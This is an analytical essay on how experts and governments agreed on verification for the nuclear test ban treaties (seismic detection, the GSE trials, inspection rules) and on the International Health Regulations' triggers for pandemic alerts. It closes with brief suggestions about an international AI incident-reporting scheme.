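Nuclear explosions in the air or the ocean are fairly easy to detect because their sound waves travel a long way, and explosions in the air also scatter radioactive debris. A deep underground explosion traps its debris in the rock, so the only sign that reaches distant instruments is the shaking of the ground, which earthquakes also cause.

The fastest of the resulting waves is the P-wave, which travels through the Earth much as sound travels through air. An explosion pushes rock outwards in all directions, so the ground at every distant station should first move up. In an earthquake, blocks of rock slide past each other, pushing on the rock in some directions and pulling on it in others, so the ground at some stations first moves down. A clear downward first movement at even one station therefore rules out an explosion. But a weak P-wave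 often emerges so gradually from the background noise that nobody can tell which way the ground moved first.

Small earthquakes are also far more common than large ones. Seismologists measure both earthquakes and explosions by magnitude, a scale on which one extra unit means waves ten times as large. US State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Delegation* (1962) gives American and British estimates of how many shallow events a monitoring system would detect in the Soviet Union each year:

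| Smallest magnitude detected | Shallow events per year |
|---|---|
| 4.75 | about 125 |
| 4.2 | about 300 |
| 3.75 | about 1,000 |

Lowering the threshold by one unit multiplies the number of events by eight. If seismologists could show that 90% of these events were earthquakes, about 12 a year would remain suspicious at the highest threshold in the table, and 100 at the lowest. The real difference would be larger, because weak events are also harder to identify. A ban that covers smaller bombs therefore needs many more inspections, and seismology cannot determine how many are worth accepting to catch a smaller bomb.

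### Seven weeks in Geneva

The Conference of Experts met from 1 July to 21 August 1958, with delegations from four Western and four communist countries. *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, an account by Scoville that the CIA later declassified, shows that data could change minds there. When the Soviet scientists presented theoretical estimates of the distance at which sound waves could reveal an explosion, three Western scientists worked overnight on records of more than 200 observations from real tests. They found that the true distances were much shorter, and the Soviet side accepted nearly all of their text. Agreement on using aircraft to collect debris took weeks longer, apparently because the Soviet delegation was waiting for instructions from Moscow, which worried about spy flights.

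The experts had much less data on underground explosions. The only nuclear explosion that had been fully contained underground was the American test Rainier, in September 1957, with a yield of 1.7 kilotons, equivalent to 1,700 tons of TNT. The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which ran the American weapons programme, first announced that instruments had detected Rainier from no more than 400 kilometres away. After scientists protested, it changed the figure to 3,700 kilometres, based on a recording from Alaska. That recording contained many other signals of similar size from the same day.

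The number of monitoring stations depended mainly on the problem of underground tests. The Western experts wanted at least five stations to record a clear first movement from each event. They calculated that doing this worldwide for explosions as small as one kiloton would take about 650 stations. The Soviet experts proposed 100 to 110. The Western side then suggested designing the system for five kilotons instead, and the two sides agreed on 160 to 170 stations on land and about ten ships.

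The experts reached agreement partly by accepting that larger explosions could go undetected, which was as much a political choice as a technical one. They expected the system to identify 90% of earthquakes as strong as a five-kiloton explosion. That would leave 20 suspicious events a year by the Soviet estimate, or 100 by the American one. The experts did not settle who would decide whether to inspect these events. The West wanted inspections to follow automatically, while the Soviet side wanted an international commission to decide each case, with a veto for every member.

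The final report concluded that "a workable and effective control system" was technically feasible, within stated limits. Eisenhower proposed formal negotiations the day after the conference ended, and they opened in Geneva on 31 October.

### How new data undid the agreement

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all rushed to test weapons before the talks began. The American series, Hardtack II, included several underground explosions, which gave seismologists much better data than Rainier had.

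American officials discussed the results on 30 December 1958. The US State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group* records that the seismic waves were only about 60% as large as Rainier had led scientists to expect, and that the first movement was harder to make out. The experts' conclusions about five-kiloton explosions now seemed to apply to explosions of about 20 kilotons. James Fisk, who had led the Western experts, explained that the main difficulty was distinguishing explosions from earthquakes, and that detecting them was not much harder than before.

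The data were compatible with several policies. Eisenhower's science advisers listed options that included ten times as many instruments at each station, more inspections, and permission for small underground tests. They thought careful changes could restore the system's effectiveness or even improve on it. The AEC, which opposed a full ban, recommended stopping only atmospheric tests for the time being, arguing that a treaty should prohibit only what others could detect and identify. Officials at the same meeting considered an atmospheric ban as a fallback in case the talks collapsed. Less than five years later, the three governments signed a similar ban.

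On 5 January 1959 the American delegation told the Soviet delegation about the new findings. The Soviets refused to consider them, arguing that the Americans had not used the type of seismometer specified in 1958. Meanwhile Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, told Congress that 700 to 3,000 earthquakes a year would be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions. Albert Latter, a physicist at RAND, a research institute that advised the US military, calculated that setting off a bomb in a huge underground cavity could make its seismic waves up to 300 times smaller.

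The Soviet government finally sent its seismologists to discuss the data in November 1959. Drawing on the verbatim records, Barth found in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* that the two sides still disagreed, even though they now had the same measurements. For Blanca, the largest underground test in the series, the Americans averaged the readings from all stations and got a magnitude of 4.8. The Soviet scientists left out stations between 1,100 and 2,500 kilometres away, where the Earth's structure weakens the waves, and got 5.1.

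They also fitted different formulas to the data. With M for magnitude and Y for the yield in kilotons, these were:

- **American:** M = 3.65 + log Y
- **Soviet:** M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y

The formulas agree for an explosion of about 45 kilotons but diverge as explosions get smaller. At one kiloton, the American formula gives a magnitude of 3.65 and the Soviet one gives 4.2. This gap of about half a unit greatly changed the number of earthquakes that inspectors might have to worry about. The 1958 conference had estimated that 10,000 earthquakes a year worldwide were stronger than a one-kiloton explosion. The Americans now put the number at 25,000, and the Soviet scientists at 3,000.

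Barth found no evidence that the Soviet scientists disbelieved their own arguments, or that the American scientists had instructions to disagree. Hans Bethe, an American physicist who supported a test ban, defended the cavity theory alongside Latter, who opposed a ban. Still, the scientists split by nationality on every disputed point. They could defend several choices about which seismic readings to use, and each delegation made the choices that suited its government. The meeting ended with separate American, British and Soviet statements.

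Later evidence showed that the American estimates had been much too pessimistic. Romney had estimated that there were about 20,000 earthquakes of magnitude 4 or more a year, but the true figure is about 7,500. He had also expected 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China to be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions. Richards and Zavales report that by the early 1970s seismologists knew the number was close to zero.

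But the method the 1958 experts relied on also failed, because the direction of the first ground movement was so often impossible to read. Measuring surface waves, which travel along the ground, worked much better because earthquakes produce them more effectively than explosions do. In a 1963 study of more than 100 earthquakes and 35 explosions, most of the earthquakes produced surface waves five to ten times as large as those from any explosion that otherwise looked the same size. Seismologists developed this into a routine test, but too late to help the negotiators.

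The experts of 1958 were therefore right that a network of about 170 stations could police a ban, but wrong about how it would do so. Richards and Zavales estimate that the network would have detected events about one-tenth the size that the Americans then wanted it to detect. Nobody could have known this from a single explosion, so the American officials who doubted the report may have been reasonable to do so.

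### The treaty of 1963

For a time the two governments seemed to be nearing agreement. In February 1960 the United States proposed banning underground tests above magnitude 4.75, which American experts took to mean about 20 kilotons. In March the Soviet Union accepted the figure, on condition that everyone also suspend smaller tests. Neither side knew that explosions of the same size could produce different magnitudes in different places. At the site in Kazakhstan where the Soviet Union later did most of its underground testing, an explosion of only 2.5 kilotons would have reached 4.75. The Soviet negotiators had accepted a much stricter limit on their own future tests than on American tests in Nevada.

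The governments still could not agree on inspections. By the winter of 1962–63 John F. Kennedy, Eisenhower's successor, wanted eight to ten a year on Soviet territory, and Khrushchev offered two or three. American experts then expected 10 to 15 unidentified seismic events above magnitude 4.75 in the Soviet Union each year. If there were 12, one of them a secret test, and inspectors chose at random, three inspections would give them a 25% chance of visiting the right place, and nine would give them a 75% chance. Better seismology could reduce the number of unidentified events, but it could not determine what chance of exposure would deter a government from cheating.

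The Soviet Union had resumed testing in September 1961, and the United States soon followed. In August 1962 the Americans and British offered two draft treaties. One banned all tests and required inspections, and the other banned all but underground tests and required no inspections. Khrushchev rejected both. After the Cuban missile crisis that October, the governments became more willing to compromise, and in July 1963 Khrushchev accepted a partial ban. Negotiators in Moscow completed the Limited Test Ban Treaty in ten days.

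The Partial Test Ban Treaty prohibits nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It does not set up any control system, so each country relies on its own instruments to watch the others.

The treaty largely follows the findings of the experts, who in 1958 were confident about detecting explosions in the air and the oceans but much less confident about detecting them underground. However, an American panel had concluded in 1962 that tests in outer space and in inland waters would be difficult to detect, and the treaty bans both. Governments apparently accepted weak verification for tests that mattered less to them. Underground tests mattered a great deal, and the US Joint Chiefs of Staff supported the treaty on condition that an extensive underground programme continue. Even with better seismology, the American government might well have wanted to leave underground tests out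 of the ban.

Radioactive fallout dropped sharply after 1963. Six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests over the next three decades, or about one a week.

### The Group of Scientific Experts

After 1963, seismologists continued to meet occasionally at the disarmament conference in Geneva. At a meeting in July 1973, two Swedish researchers, Hans Israelsson and Ola Dahlman, concluded that occasional meetings would achieve little and that experts needed to work together continuously. *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025) describes how other delegations came to support the idea. On 22 July 1976, the conference created the Ad Hoc Group of Scientific Experts, usually called the GSE. Its members, mostly seismologists, represented governments on both sides of the Cold War.

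The group's task was to specify a network of seismic stations, the communication links between them, and centres to process the data. Nobody asked it to declare whether verification was good enough for a ban. Expert groups of this kind have no mandate to negotiate treaties, according to *Defining a Group of Scientific Experts for Disarmament Verification* (2017) by VERTIC, a British organisation that studies how to verify treaties. VERTIC adds that the group started when there was little or no political appetite for a ban, and that its research was not connected to political negotiations.

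The Group of Scientific Experts needed unanimous agreement on all its reports and procedures, according to North and Stead's *The GSETT-3 Experiment and the Prototype International Data Center*. Unanimity may have been easier to reach than in the IPCC's approval meetings, because a government could approve a format for exchanging data without accepting any limit on its weapons.

Under the group's plan for exchanging data, each station would routinely send a short summary of every signal, giving details such as its arrival time and strength. It would send the full recording only on request, for events of particular interest. This suited the technology of the 1970s, when experts sent their summaries by telex at about 80 bits per second. It also avoided long-standing political objections to sharing continuous recordings.

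Three worldwide trials tested the design:

| Trial | What countries exchanged | Where they processed it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | Summaries of signals, mainly by telex | Experimental international centres | A first test of routine exchange on a global scale |
| 1991 | Summaries and full recordings, for six weeks | Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Arlington, Virginia | Many countries could follow the procedures, but the four centres' results were hard to reconcile |
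| 1995–2000 | Continuous recordings from the main stations | Arlington alone | One centre could produce a regular list of the world's seismic events |

In 1991, as in the dispute of 1959, separate teams reached results that did not match. This time the experts could change the design, and they concluded that one centre would be better than four. This conclusion did not weaken anyone's negotiating position.

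*Monitoring a CTBT* (Ringdal, 1996) reviewed the first year of the third trial, when 45 countries were supplying data from 42 primary and 85 auxiliary stations. In regions with enough stations, the network detected and located events about as well as expected from theory. But coverage was uneven, and the experts still had much to do before they could locate every event on land to within an area of 1,000 square kilometres. Recruiting countries had also taken much longer than the experts expected.

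Analysts had to correct much of the automatic processing. They rejected about half of the events the computers flagged and added others the computers had missed, which made up about a tenth of the final lists. In May 1996 two teams of analysts worked through the data independently to see how far their judgement affected the results. Their lists differed mainly over events near the network's detection limit. In 1959 the American and Soviet teams had failed to agree on the magnitude of an explosion of about 20 kilotons.

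By the time the trial ended in February 2000, more than 50 countries had taken part and the centre had listed 99,212 events, or about 53 a day.

### What the 1996 treaty took from the trials

Negotiations on a complete ban began in Geneva in January 1994. By August 1996 the conference had failed to reach consensus (Peace and Health Blog, *30 years later the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)*, 2026). Supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in September. The treaty prohibits all nuclear explosions, including those underground.

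Its seismic network closely follows the one in the third trial. It has 50 primary stations that send data continuously and 120 auxiliary stations that send data on request. Most of the proposed primary stations were already taking part in the trial in January 1996. A single International Data Centre in Vienna processes the results. It took over from the centre in Arlington in February 2000 and received its software in stages. Three other networks monitor sound in the oceans, sound in the atmosphere, and radioactive material in the air.

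The Vienna centre measures each event and screens out those that look natural, but it leaves governments to judge whether any of the rest were nuclear tests. The diplomats also settled the question that the experts of 1958 had left open, by requiring at least 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's Executive Council to approve an inspection. No single country can veto an inspection, but a seismic signal does not automatically trigger one. Seismologists can therefore report what they measure without formally accusing anyone, which probably makes it easier for rival governments to share data.

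The treaty has still not entered into force, because all 44 countries listed in its text must ratify it first. On 7 July 2026 Tonga became the 179th country to ratify it, according to *Tonga ratifies CTBT, completing Treaty universalisation in Pacific region* (2026) by the CTBTO, which runs the network. The United States and China have signed but not ratified, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

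In late 2025 the American and Russian governments both threatened to resume testing. Lederer's *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) reports that Donald Trump accused Russia and China of carrying out tests, which they denied. The monitoring network operates in the meantime, but The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026) reports that a lack of money threatens it. About 250 experts from more than 60 countries were practising on-site inspections in Namibia in November 2026, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026), though nobody can order a real inspection until the treaty takes effect.

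### Did technical agreement bring either treaty about?

Politics explains the dates of both treaties much better than technical agreement does. The partial ban came nearly five years after the experts' report and nine months after the Cuban missile crisis. By then, public alarm over fallout had grown, and Khrushchev had dropped his demand for a halt to underground testing.

In the late 1960s seismologists reached the level of monitoring that the United States had wanted in 1963. If poor monitoring had been the main obstacle, a complete ban should have followed fairly soon. Governments discussed one briefly in the late 1970s, but serious multilateral negotiations began only in 1994, after the Cold War had ended and several nuclear powers had suspended testing. This suggests that poor monitoring was not the only reason the United States objected to a complete ban in 1963. The evidence is not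 conclusive, because Soviet resistance to inspections and the possibility of hiding tests in underground cavities remained problems.

Politics also affected the experts' work. North and Stead attribute the continuous exchange of recordings in the third trial to rapid political changes, which removed the old objections. Governments signed the complete ban in September 1996, more than three years before that trial ended, so they did not wait for its final results.

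The group's influence is easier to see in the treaty's rules on verification. Around 1960, diplomats argued over whether a network that existed only on paper should have 15 or 21 monitoring stations in the Soviet Union. Negotiators in the 1990s could adapt a network that was already running. This probably saved time, but it is impossible to tell how much from this comparison, because relations between the governments were also far better by then. Dahlman, who chaired the group from 1983, concluded that experts can usefully prepare for a treaty before governments commit to negotiating one. He had an interest in thinking so, but the close match between the trial network and the treaty's network supports his conclusion.

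Even after the detection system had been tested, doubts about verification were a key reason the US Senate rejected the test ban treaty in 1999, according to Woo and Hoell in *Leveraging the CTBT's verification provisions for promoting entry-into-force*.

The two groups of experts differed most in what depended on their findings. In 1958 a small change in a seismic formula could mean many more foreign inspectors on Soviet territory, and talks opened ten weeks after the experts reported. The later group had years to make and correct mistakes while no treaty was at stake. This is an argument for starting joint tests of AI models before any negotiation depends on the results.

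The later group also had far more research and data to draw on, for reasons unrelated to its rules. The US Defense Department had increased funding for seismology more than thirtyfold in the early 1960s, partly because of the failures in Geneva. The 1963 treaty, a partial ban, still permitted underground explosions, which gave seismologists hundreds of examples to study and so helped make a complete ban easier to verify.

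### What the experts did not have to decide

Both groups assessed whether others would notice a violation. Neither had to say whether nuclear testing was dangerous enough to ban, so their work did not produce a shared assessment of the risk. Pauling and Teller could have kept disagreeing about the cancer risk from fallout without affecting seismic detection.

Governments could support a ban for different reasons. Some people wanted to stop fallout, others to slow the arms race or to keep more countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. In December 1958 Eisenhower's science advisers noted that ending tests in the atmosphere would address worldwide concern about fallout but would probably do little to limit weapons. The 1963 treaty could therefore count as a success for a government that cared mostly about fallout and as a first step for one that cared mostly about the arms race.

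Agreement was easier because everyone knew what a nuclear explosion was, so governments could prohibit the act without agreeing on how much harm it did. Even the 1963 treaty's exception for underground tests does not depend on harm. An underground explosion violates the treaty if it spreads radioactive debris outside the country's territory, whether or not the debris would make anyone ill.

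## How states agree in advance on what triggers a pandemic alert

The International Health Regulations of 2005 have governments agree on a procedure in advance, because health officials do not know which disease will cause the next epidemic and governments may still disagree about the danger weeks after a new disease appears. The negotiators of the nuclear test bans did not have this problem, since they knew exactly what act they wanted to prohibit. The regulations set out which questions an official must ask about a strange illness, which answers oblige the country to report it, and who decides whether it is an international emergency.

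The regulations legally bind 196 countries, including every member of the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, according to WHO's *International Health Regulations*. Governments have found it much harder to agree on who bears the cost of an alert and who gets the vaccines.

### From three diseases to four questions

The first version of the regulations, in 1969, covered six diseases. By 1981 governments had cut the list to cholera, yellow fever and plague, according to *International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024), a release from PAHO, WHO's regional body for the Americas. A list works only for dangers that governments have already agreed on. SARS, a new lung disease, was not on the list when it appeared in southern China in late 2002, so the regulations did not require China to report it. By the summer of 2003 it had reached more than two dozen countries.

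Governments also had good reason to hide diseases that were on the list. When plague broke out in the Indian city of Surat in 1994, other countries stopped flights and refused Indian goods. Fewer than 100 people died, but by a common estimate the episode cost India nearly $2 billion.

The 2005 version replaced the list with a flow chart, the *Decision instrument for the assessment and notification of events*. A single case of smallpox, SARS, polio caused by the wild virus, or a new type of human influenza still requires a report every time. For any other event, officials answer four questions:

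1. Is its impact on public health serious?
2. Is it unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
4. Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

A country has 48 hours to assess an event. If it answers yes to at least two of the questions, it must notify WHO within the next 24 hours, according to WHO's *Reporting events*.

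Any two "yes" answers are enough to require a report, so officials do not need to know what the disease is or how it spreads. An unexplained illness that kills several nurses in a week is both serious and unusual, so a government must report it whether it expects the illness to fade away or become a catastrophe. The fourth question is about how other governments will react, so a health ministry that wants to keep quiet because it fears a trade ban has already answered yes to that question.

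The procedure still leaves room for judgement. In a 2011 study in the *Bulletin of the World Health Organization*, Haustein and colleagues gave national officials fictitious outbreaks and found that the officials often, but by no means always, agreed on which ones to report to WHO. Politicians can also get involved. In Britain, officials seek approval from the health ministry before notifying WHO even of a confirmed disease on the short list, according to the UK government's *International Health Regulations 2005 UK National Focal Point communications protocol*. The deadlines start only when an authority learns of the illness, so a country with few clinics can notify WHO very late without breaking any rule.

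### How a report becomes an emergency

If WHO hears a rumour of an outbreak from doctors, newspapers or another country, it can ask the government concerned to verify it, and that government must give at least an initial reply within 24 hours. Governments that report an outbreak themselves get some protection, because WHO generally keeps the details from other countries until the disease has spread abroad or local control looks likely to fail.

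WHO's Director-General then decides whether the event is a "public health emergency of international concern", meaning an extraordinary event that threatens other countries through the spread of disease and may need a coordinated response. The Director-General consults the affected government and a committee of outside experts. If the government objects and the two sides can't agree within 48 hours, the Director-General considers the committee's advice and decides without the government's consent. By contrast, an inspection under the 1996 test ban treaty needs the votes of 30 governments.

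Governments probably accepted this loss of control because a declaration requires so little of them. It results in "temporary recommendations", which governments may ignore and which expire after three months unless WHO renews them. The regulations therefore contain a binding trigger for reporting an event but not for acting on it.

An agreement on AI could use this design, perhaps for the AI incident channel that Washington and Beijing announced in 2026. Officials could ask whether a model had done serious harm, whether its developer had expected the behaviour, and whether the same model was running abroad, without agreeing on how likely a loss of control is. The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* groups WHO's monitoring of epidemics with other systems in which governments assess themselves and report to the UN, and warns that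 such reports vary in quality and can arrive late. This weakness could be worse for AI, because doctors and relatives notice when people fall ill, but outsiders may see nothing when a model misbehaves inside a company.

### An Ebola outbreak goes through the procedure

In 2026 an outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo tested the procedure on a disease that local laboratories at first failed to recognise. The dates come mainly from WHO's first account of the outbreak (WHO, 2026).

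| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 24 April | A health worker in Ituri province falls ill, and later dies |
| 5 May | WHO receives an alert about an unknown illness that has killed four health workers within four days |
| 13 May | A Congolese response team investigates |
| 15 May | The national laboratory confirms Bundibugyo virus, a rare relative of the usual Ebola virus; Uganda confirms a case in a traveller from Congo |
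| 17 May | The Director-General declares an international emergency |
| 19 May | The expert committee meets and agrees |
| 22 May | WHO issues temporary recommendations |

On 5 May, ten days before anyone knew the cause, an official could already have answered yes to the first two questions. This mattered because the first laboratory results were misleading. A laboratory in the provincial capital tested 20 samples and found nothing, because its standard Ebola machine cannot detect Bundibugyo virus. The alert seems to have mattered more than the two countries' official notifications, which WHO was still following up on when it published its account.

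The Director-General declared the emergency only two days after the laboratory's confirmation. WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) gave the reasons, including two patients in Uganda with no apparent link to each other, signs of a much larger hidden outbreak, and the lack of an approved vaccine. This was the first time a Director-General had declared an emergency before convening the committee, according to remarks WHO (2026) published on 20 May.

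In its recommendations, WHO asked Congo and Uganda to report cases daily and screen departing travellers, and asked every country to report quarterly on what it had done (*First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee*, 2026). It advised against suspending flights or turning travellers away. By 20 May the Director-General had released $3.9 million from WHO's emergency fund.

A fast alert did not contain the outbreak. By 17 November Congo had 11,613 confirmed cases and 5,678 deaths, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), and the virus had also reached Kenya and Nigeria. The outbreak involved three problems that a set of agreed questions cannot help with. Fighting in Ituri kept health teams from tracing people who had been in contact with the sick, 452 of the 720 deaths in the most recent three weeks occurred outside treatment centres, and the virus had been spreading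 for at least three weeks before anyone identified it.

### What went wrong in January 2020

The same procedure was in force when COVID-19 appeared. On 31 December 2019 WHO staff learned of a cluster of pneumonia in Wuhan from a public notice by the city's health commission. On 1 January they asked the Chinese government to verify the report. Chinese officials replied on 3 January, after the 24-hour limit, that 44 people had pneumonia of unknown cause and 11 of them were severely ill. By then the answers to the first two questions were clearly yes.

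The information China shared next was incomplete. Chinese laboratories sequenced the virus in the first days of January, but the sequence was not public until 11 January, when a team in Shanghai released it through an Australian colleague. Wuhan's official count stayed at 41 cases from 11 to 16 January. Chinese officials did not confirm that the virus was spreading between people until 20 January, a week after Thailand had found the first case abroad.

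The emergency committee met on 22 and 23 January and was almost evenly divided. There were 557 confirmed cases and 17 deaths, nearly all in China. Several members thought it too early for a declaration, and some disliked having to choose between a full emergency and nothing. When the committee met again on 30 January, China had 7,711 confirmed cases and 18 other countries had found the virus. The members now agreed that the outbreak was an emergency, and the Director-General declared one the same day.

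Governments reacted very differently to the declaration. South Korea approved a test within days and began tracing contacts on a large scale. Dozens of countries restricted travel from China, against WHO's advice. Many others, including several in Europe, did little until their own hospitals began to fill in March.

Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand, and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, a former president of Liberia, led an independent review requested by WHO's member states. Their panel's report, *COVID-19: Make it the Last Pandemic* (2021), concluded that the outbreak probably met the criteria for an emergency by 22 January 2020. It described February as a lost month, in which most governments chose to wait and see. It also argued that the regulations slowed WHO down and gave governments too little reason to report quickly, and recommended that WHO be free to publish what it knew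 without a government's approval.

Disagreement about the danger delayed the committee by eight days, because its members read the same figures differently. Governments that waited in February had received the same declaration as South Korea. But a government's view of a danger also depends on what it would have to do about it. South Korea had fought an outbreak of MERS, a related virus, in 2015, and had since changed its laws and prepared laboratories to approve tests quickly, which made it easier to take the warning seriously.

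### The price of raising the alarm

An earlier Ebola outbreak shows more clearly how the harm an alert might cause can prevent one. In June 2019, ten months into an epidemic in eastern Congo, the virus crossed into Uganda. The emergency committee still advised against a declaration. Its acting chair, Preben Aavitsland, explained that there was little to gain and potentially a lot to lose, because other countries might respond by closing borders and cutting trade. The members knew how dangerous Ebola was, but they worried about what a declaration would do to Congo. They advised in favour of one only in July, after a case in the city of Goma.

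South Africa experienced what the committee had feared. In November 2021 its scientists promptly announced a new variant of the COVID-19 virus, later named Omicron. Within a day, Britain announced that it would suspend flights from southern Africa, and many other countries soon did the same. The South African government complained that these countries were punishing it for good science. Dutch laboratories later found the variant in samples taken before the announcement, so it had already reached Europe when the bans hit the country that reported it first.

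The regulations try to limit such penalties. A government may go further than WHO advises, but if it seriously disrupts travel or trade, it must give WHO its scientific reasons. Nobody can make it lift the restrictions or compensate the country that reported. A trigger for AI incidents would need to deal with the same problem. If a government reported a dangerous failure in one of its companies' models, other countries might ban that model while keeping quiet about failures in their own.

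### Can governments agree on who is prepared?

The 2005 regulations also require countries to build the laboratories, surveillance and emergency services needed to detect and fight an outbreak. In 2016 WHO introduced the Joint External Evaluation, a voluntary process for measuring these capacities. A country first scores itself, then a team of foreign experts visits and agrees on the final scores with its officials. They score about 50 indicators from 1 (no capacity) to 5 (capacity the country can sustain).

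The Global Health Security Index compares countries without their permission. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American security organisation, produced it with Johns Hopkins University and the research arm of *The Economist*. The first edition, in October 2019, used public information to rank 195 countries. The United States came first with 83.5 points out of 100, Britain came second with 77.9, and New Zealand was 35th with 54. Within a year COVID-19 had killed hundreds of thousands of Americans and about 25 New Zealanders.

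*The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* compared these two preparedness scores with deaths per million people up to 1 July 2020. The scores agreed well with each other, with a correlation of 0.82 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Their correlations with deaths were only 0.31 for the index and 0.37 for the evaluation, and better-prepared countries tended to report more deaths, the opposite of what would be expected. Squaring these correlations shows that the index could account for about 10% of the differences in deaths between countries, and the evaluation about 14%.

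This result depended partly on when it was measured. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, followed Britain and the larger EU countries for longer. Early in the pandemic, countries with higher scores had more deaths per person (a correlation of 0.52). The link had vanished by the end of 2020, and by July 2021 it had reversed, to −0.55. The group is small, so a few countries could have changed the result, and vaccines had also arrived by July 2021.

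Another reply is that better-prepared countries tend to record more of their deaths. Suppose COVID-19 kills 1,000 people in each of two countries, and the better-prepared one records 900 of the deaths while the other records 300. The better-prepared country then appears to have done three times as badly. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* corrected for missing records and for the older populations of richer countries. Before the corrections, a higher index score went with slightly more deaths 300 days after a country's first case. Afterwards, each 10% increase in the score went with about 10% fewer deaths, although the margin of error ran from no effect to a fall of nearly 20%.

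Joint External Evaluation scores may also predict deaths from ordinary diseases better than deaths from a pandemic. Jain, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Joint External Evaluation scores and communicable disease deaths*, note that earlier studies had linked higher scores to fewer deaths from communicable diseases. *Evaluation of joint external evaluation to COVID-19 and other infectious diseases* found the same pattern across 96 countries for diseases other than COVID-19, but the scores had limited value in predicting COVID-19 deaths.

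The replies partly defend the scores, but they don't explain the United States' poor results. The scores measure what a government could do, but leave out much of what determines whether it will act and whether people will cooperate. In a 2022 study of 177 countries in *The Lancet*, the COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators found no clear link between preparedness scores and infection rates, but they found fewer infections where people trusted their government and one another. Governments had a shared and fairly consistent measure of readiness in 2019, but it was a poor predictor of which of them would do badly.

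### Indonesia stops sending samples

Nobody in the bird flu dispute that began in 2007 denied that the virus was dangerous. The H5N1 strain had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, and Indonesia had more deaths than any other country. For decades, countries had sent influenza virus samples for free to a network of laboratories that WHO coordinated, and these laboratories passed suitable samples to vaccine manufacturers.

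Indonesia stopped sending its H5N1 samples after learning that an Australian company had developed a vaccine from an Indonesian strain. The health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, argued that poor countries gave away their viruses and then could not afford the vaccines made from them. Wealthy governments had already reserved much of the world's capacity to make pandemic vaccine. The International Health Regulations of 2005 did not clearly settle whether Indonesia had to share its samples, because they require governments to share information about an outbreak but do not expressly mention samples.

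Critics replied that Indonesia was endangering everyone, itself included, since scientists needed the samples to see whether the virus was starting to spread between people. But that danger also gave Indonesia leverage, because other countries would have had no reason to bargain for the samples if they had thought H5N1 harmless. The 2009 influenza pandemic, caused by a different strain, then supported Indonesia's complaint. Rich countries bought most of the early vaccine, and most of the roughly 78 million doses that WHO distributed to poorer countries arrived after the worst was over.

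In May 2011, after four years of talks, governments adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework. Under it, countries share samples of influenza viruses that could cause a pandemic. A vaccine manufacturer that wants the samples signs a contract with WHO and picks at least two commitments from a list, such as donating at least 10% of its pandemic vaccine as it comes off the production line, or reserving at least 10% for WHO at affordable prices. Manufacturers also pay half the running costs of WHO's laboratory network, and their half came to about $28 million a year.

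This is an example of what bargaining theorists call a side payment. The governments reached agreement by changing who got what, without any new finding about the virus. It is less certain that the deal will hold, because no influenza pandemic has occurred since 2009 and no manufacturer has yet had to hand over doses while its own government was demanding them. The framework also covers only influenza, so it did not apply to COVID-19. By the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in the poorest countries had received a dose of COVID-19 vaccine.

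### The amendments of 2024

After COVID-19, governments negotiated changes to the regulations alongside a new treaty. They adopted the changes on 1 June 2024, and the changes took effect in September 2025 for 182 of the 196 parties. Eleven governments rejected them. Seven of them, including Germany and Canada, said they needed parliamentary approval first, while the United States and three others seem to have objected on political grounds, mostly over sovereignty.

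The main addition is a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency". The European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024) reproduces its definition. A communicable disease must meet the test for an international emergency. It must also have spread widely, overwhelmed health systems and seriously disrupted societies or economies, or be at high risk of doing so. Finally, it must require a rapid international response involving all of government and society. In May 2026 the Director-General ruled that the Ebola outbreak did not qualify.

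In January 2020 some committee members wanted a warning short of a full emergency. Governments considered adding one, called an "early action alert", but rejected it. They also did not give WHO the freedom to publish whatever it knew. Before the amendments, the text said that WHO "may" share what it knows with other countries if a government refuses help with an outbreak. It now says that WHO "should" do so when the size of the risk justifies it. The amendments therefore do fairly little to prevent delays like those of January 2020.

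### A treaty waiting for its annex

Governments adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025. The United States had announced its withdrawal from WHO that January and took no part in the final talks. In committee the day before the adoption, 124 countries voted in favour, none voted against and 11 abstained. The agreement extends the 2011 bargain to other diseases. In a pandemic emergency, participating manufacturers would make 20% of their vaccines, medicines and tests available to WHO as they produced them, donating at least half of that.

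Governments left the details of "pathogen access and benefit-sharing" to an annex, and countries cannot sign the Pandemic Agreement until they have adopted that annex. They missed their first deadline, in May 2026. Talks in November also ended without a text, and the target is now the World Health Assembly of May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

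*PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) describes two rival designs, a "federated" model from the African countries and a "hybrid" one from the European Union. Both include a network of laboratories and legally binding contracts. They differ on where samples and genetic sequences should be kept, how others may use them, and when a company starts to owe something in return. Under the African model, countries or regions would keep their own samples and data, and a manufacturer would have to sign a contract with WHO before getting access.

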